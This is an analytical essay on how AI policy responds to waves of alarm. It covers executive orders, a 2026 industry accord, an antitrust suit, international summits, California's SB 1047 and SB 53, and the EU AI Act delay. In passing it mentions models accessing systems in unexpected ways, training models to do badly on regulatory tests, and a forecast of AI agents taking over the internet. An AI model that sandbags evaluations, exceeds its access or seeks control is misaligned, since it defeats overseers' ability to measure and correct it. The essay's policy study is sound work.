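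A change in AI policy that follows an alarm may still have another cause. If a shift in beliefs caused it, we would expect the change to come soon after the shift and to match the harm people fear. If an election caused it, we would expect the new government to do what it promised in the campaign, whatever has happened to opinion since. If industry pressure caused it, we would expect rules close to what companies asked for. If rivalry with another country caused it, we would expect officials to relax rules when they fear falling behind, even if they still believe in the danger.

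### The executive order of 2023 and its revocation

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, seven months after the open letter calling for a pause. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report their safety tests to the government, and it gave agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines.

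Belief explains the timing of this order fairly well. Company heads met officials at the White House in May, and by September 15 companies had made voluntary safety commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) says the order built on those commitments. Bruce Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had also grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. But the administration had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT, so officials would probably have acted on discrimination and privacy even without the alarm.

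Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The election explains this better than any change in belief. In December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025, which may have made the revocation easier, but Trump had made his promise before that fall. Some technology investors had also campaigned against the order.

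The entry for *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct, but some of its effects remained. Federal agencies had reported finishing every task due within 270 days, and revoking the order could not undo that work. The government also kept the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up in 2023, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Trump's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for removing regulation but, according to AGORA's summary, also prioritized testing AI systems and assessing their risks to national security. This fits Downs's observation that institutions tend to outlive the alarm that produced them.

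### The accord of September 2026

Trump signed another AI order on 2 June 2026, before the summer's break-ins became public. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises the order's aims as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and protecting government and private computer systems from attack. Computer security was therefore already on the administration's agenda when the September warnings came.

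On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Under its text, the steps could be turned into law "over time".

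The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene its independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

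Changes in belief and new evidence best explain the accord's timing. It came three weeks after Coxon resigned, and the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. The planned controls also match the summer's events. They are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. However, the midterm elections were five weeks away, so the administration had a reason to calm voters whether or not it had become more worried.

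Industry preferences and rivalry with China better explain the contents of the executive order and industry accord. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to. None of the steps limits how fast a company may develop AI, which was the main subject of Amodei's essay. On the day he signed the order, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology and described a race with China in which there was no second place. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

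The United States and China had agreed a week earlier to open a channel for handling AI incidents, so their rivalry did not rule out all cooperation. But Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead.

### The antitrust suit

Agreeing in public about AI risk can have legal consequences. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX, over what they called an illegal agreement to slow down. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded in agreement on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay. The plaintiffs say a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less than they would be under competition, and they also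 cite the July letter from AI company employees as an early sign of coordination. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements.

The case raises the same problem as when the forecasters all moved their dates at once. Competitors often do the same thing at the same time without an agreement, because they face the same events or watch one another. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that a complaint about parallel behaviour must also include facts that suggest an agreement. Three similar replies to one essay could reflect the summer's break-ins, a wish not to look reckless beside Anthropic, or acceptance of an offer.

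Some of the evidence could help either side. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, which the plaintiffs can present as an admission that such talks are otherwise risky. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. He might have meant going ahead with the other companies or improving OpenAI's own safety work alone. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow itself down and that companies may ask Congress for rules.

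Officials have shown little interest in a waiver. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would support one. The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning that it would protect them from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines.

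Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. For instance, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The suit may still make executives more careful about agreeing with one another in public, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the executives share a belief.

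### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain announced the first international AI safety summit in June 2023, about a week after the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Alarm is a good explanation for the summit's subject and speed, although the British government also wanted the country to become a centre for AI companies.

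The Paris summit of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the French hosts gave investment and economic opportunity much more prominence than earlier summits had. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, told the audience that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, which China signed. A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

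A loss of belief in the danger does not explain this change well. Most of the forecasters tracked in the LessWrong comparison had brought their AGI dates forward in 2023 and 2024, so specialists were expecting powerful AI sooner when governments began to play down safety. The American change followed an election, but Britain's came under a Labour government that had been in office since the previous July. Its spokesman complained that the statement lacked practical clarity and did not do enough on national security. Rivalry probably contributed too. Weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and European leaders were worried about falling behind both countries.

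### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, include a way to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harms such as mass deaths. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by size and cost even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

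Industry pressure is the most likely main reason for the veto. OpenAI, Google, Meta, many investors and several of California's Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill. Newsom's objection was also reasonable, so the lobbying does not prove that he acted against his own judgment. A drop in concern about AI is a less likely cause, because the legislature had approved the bill only a month earlier.

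Newsom asked a group of academics to study the problem, and they reported in June 2025. That September he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

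SB 53 became law in a quiet year, when many well-known forecasters were moving their AGI dates later, which suggests that legislators can act on AI after an alarm has peaked. But the 2023 warnings helped put the subject before the legislature. SB 53 descended from SB 1047, which its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced the year after those warnings. SB 53 was the milder bill and came out of a long negotiation afterwards.

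### The delay to the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so the 2023 warnings did not cause it. Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The public release of these models is a likely reason for the addition, and the warnings may have strengthened the case for extra duties on the most powerful ones.

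In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and presented it as a way to prevent legal uncertainty, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

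Late technical standards made the old date hard to meet. Two European standards bodies were supposed to deliver them by April 2025, then by August 2025, and missed both deadlines. They published the first standard in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

Industry pressure and concern about competitiveness also mattered. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, longer than the 12 and 16 months they eventually got. *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (Council of the EU, 2026) lists the change among ten packages that the Commission had proposed since February 2025 to simplify EU law on subjects from farming to chemicals, so the wider programme did not begin with a change of mind about AI. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, sees the AI changes as reflecting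 a growing political debate about how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains that the EU only gave itself more time (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

The same package also banned tools that make fake nude images of people without their consent, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company. Alarm about one harm thus led to a new ban while the EU delayed rules on others. The delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which are the most relevant to the September warnings. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the EU could begin to enforce them a year later. The September alarm had not brought the postponed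 dates forward by 21 October, when the research briefing still listed the later ones.

### How easily each instrument comes undone

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company alone, at any time | In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons |
| Executive order | The current president, with a signature | Biden's AI order lasted 448 days |
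| Statute | A legislature, or a court that strikes it down | The EU took about seven months to postpone its high-risk rules |
| Treaty | Each member country, usually after giving notice | The United States has twice left the Paris climate agreement |

Agencies do not always follow an order even while it is in force. On the day of the accord, Trump signed another order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used the old term more than two months later, although Trump had called people who avoided the new one "the enemy". Agencies may be even slower to carry out orders that need staff and money.

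A statute has more protection, partly because the people who want to repeal it need to agree on what comes next. State statutes also have some protection from the White House. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he could not repeal California's SB 53 himself. Only the state legislature, Congress or a court can stop it from applying.

Treaties look like the most durable instrument, but much depends on what a member would lose by leaving. Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris agreement took effect in November 2020, Biden rejoined early the next year, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he revoked Biden's AI order. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although any member can leave on three months' notice. Governments stay because they want their neighbours to stay too.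 A treaty limiting dangerous AI would probably last only if its members had the same reason to stay, and each would need to be able to check that the others were complying.

### A rule with two thresholds

A rule can also be unstable because of how it is written. Suppose a government surveys experts every year about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and requires companies to obtain a licence whenever the average answer is 10% or above. Small changes around 10% could then switch the requirement on and off from year to year. The rule would be more stable if it started requiring licences at 10% and stopped only when the average fell below 5%. Thermostats use a similar gap between the temperatures at which heating turns on and off.

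| Year | Expert estimate | Licence required, one threshold | Licence required, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | No | No |
| 2 | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 8% | No | Yes |
| 4 | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 6% | No | Yes |

The rule with one threshold changes four times in five years, while the rule with two changes once. The drawback of the second rule is that the government requires licences in years 3 and 5, when the estimate is below 10%. If the 12% estimate came from a mistaken report and the true figure was 6%, the licence requirement could continue for decades after everyone had learned of the mistake.

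To decide whether that price is worth paying, let S be the cost of one change of rule, including new staff, new paperwork and lost investment, and let C be the annual cost of a licence requirement that nobody needs. The two-threshold rule avoids three changes and adds two unnecessary years, so it is cheaper if

3S > 2C

that is, if one change costs more than about eight months of unnecessary licences. If licences are still useful when the risk is 6% or 8%, the two-threshold rule does better than this.

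Shared sources make policy more likely to change when the risk has not. Suppose the true risk stays at 8%, and each of 100 experts typically errs by five points in either direction. If their errors are unrelated, their average estimate will almost never reach 10%. If shared sources give the errors a correlation of 0.5, the average will reach 10% about 29% of the time. If the shared error is also new each year, a rule with one threshold would change policy in about four years out of ten, and the two-threshold rule in a little over two.

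Averaging across years helps less than expected. The two-year averages in the example are 8%, 10%, 9.5% and 8.5%, so a rule based on them would start in year 3, a year late, and end in year 4.

### Other ways to steady a rule

Officials can avoid relying on surveys of belief by tying rules to something measurable. Biden's order based its duties on whether a model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 uses the same threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks. News stories don't change these thresholds, but the thresholds go out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

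Tests of what models can do measure the danger more directly. A law could require an outside inspection once a model succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. METR measured just over three hours in May 2026. But officials would then depend on METR's method, and the AI Futures Project found a faster trend when it switched to a new version of METR's test. Companies might also train models to do badly on a test that triggers regulation. A law could reduce both problems by naming several tests and allowing a regulator to replace them after public consultation.

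Review dates force legislators to reconsider a rule after the alarm has passed, but do not determine what they will decide. Congress gave its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons a ten-year limit and let it expire. It also put time limits on some of the surveillance powers it granted after the attacks of September 2001, then extended them repeatedly until some lapsed in 2020. Under SB 53's milder version, a state department must recommend each year, starting by 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The accord has no renewal or expiry date.

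Standing expert bodies keep working when politicians lose interest. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025, just before the Paris summit turned to other subjects. Britain's institute also kept working after its name changed, and in 2026 it was one of the few sources outside the companies to report on a model's behaviour. But such a body can become a shared source, and hundreds of officials repeating its view can then be mistaken for hundreds of independent opinions. Publishing members' initial individual answers alongside the agreed conclusion, as the Delphi method allows, would show where they disagreed.

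### Whether stability is worth having

Critics of policy made during an alarm have good examples. Biden's order required a lot of work from companies and agencies and lasted less than 15 months. Companies that prepared on time for the EU's August 2026 deadline spent money early, and those that waited lost nothing. If this happens often, companies will learn to ignore new rules until they see which ones survive, which weakens even the good ones. Alarm can also leave behind an expensive rule that does little good, and people whose jobs depend on it will then defend it.

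The other view starts from Baumgartner and Jones's finding that most subjects get little attention most of the time. If legislators ignore a danger in normal years, a rule written in a hurry may be the only one available. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Within a year they had set up a direct line between their governments and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which negotiators had been discussing for years. The treaty is still in force, although the fear was temporary.

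Stable policy can also be wrong for a long time. American health officials considered the dangers of lead in petrol in 1925 and found no reason to ban it. For the next four decades, most of the research came from manufacturers and was reassuring. Policy stayed the same because hardly anyone outside the industry was checking that research, and the government did not begin to phase lead out until the 1970s.

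The AI record offers some support to each side. Alarm helped start the safety institutes, the scientific report and the bill that became SB 53. It was less useful for settling details, since the accord's commitments had no dates and the 2023 order had no support in Congress to protect it from the next president. This suggests using an alarm to create a body or a draft law, and setting the costly requirements later, once people have had time to check them. But waiting also gives opponents time to organise, and SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed.

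If the alarm is about something that may happen within a year or two, there may be no later chance to act. Amodei thought a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, and SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047. An official who believed Amodei's forecast would have good reason to accept a clumsy rule now, ideally with an expiry date. An official who thought the forecast was probably a few years early would do better to have a statute drafted and use the accord's January deadlines to test which voluntary steps belong in it.
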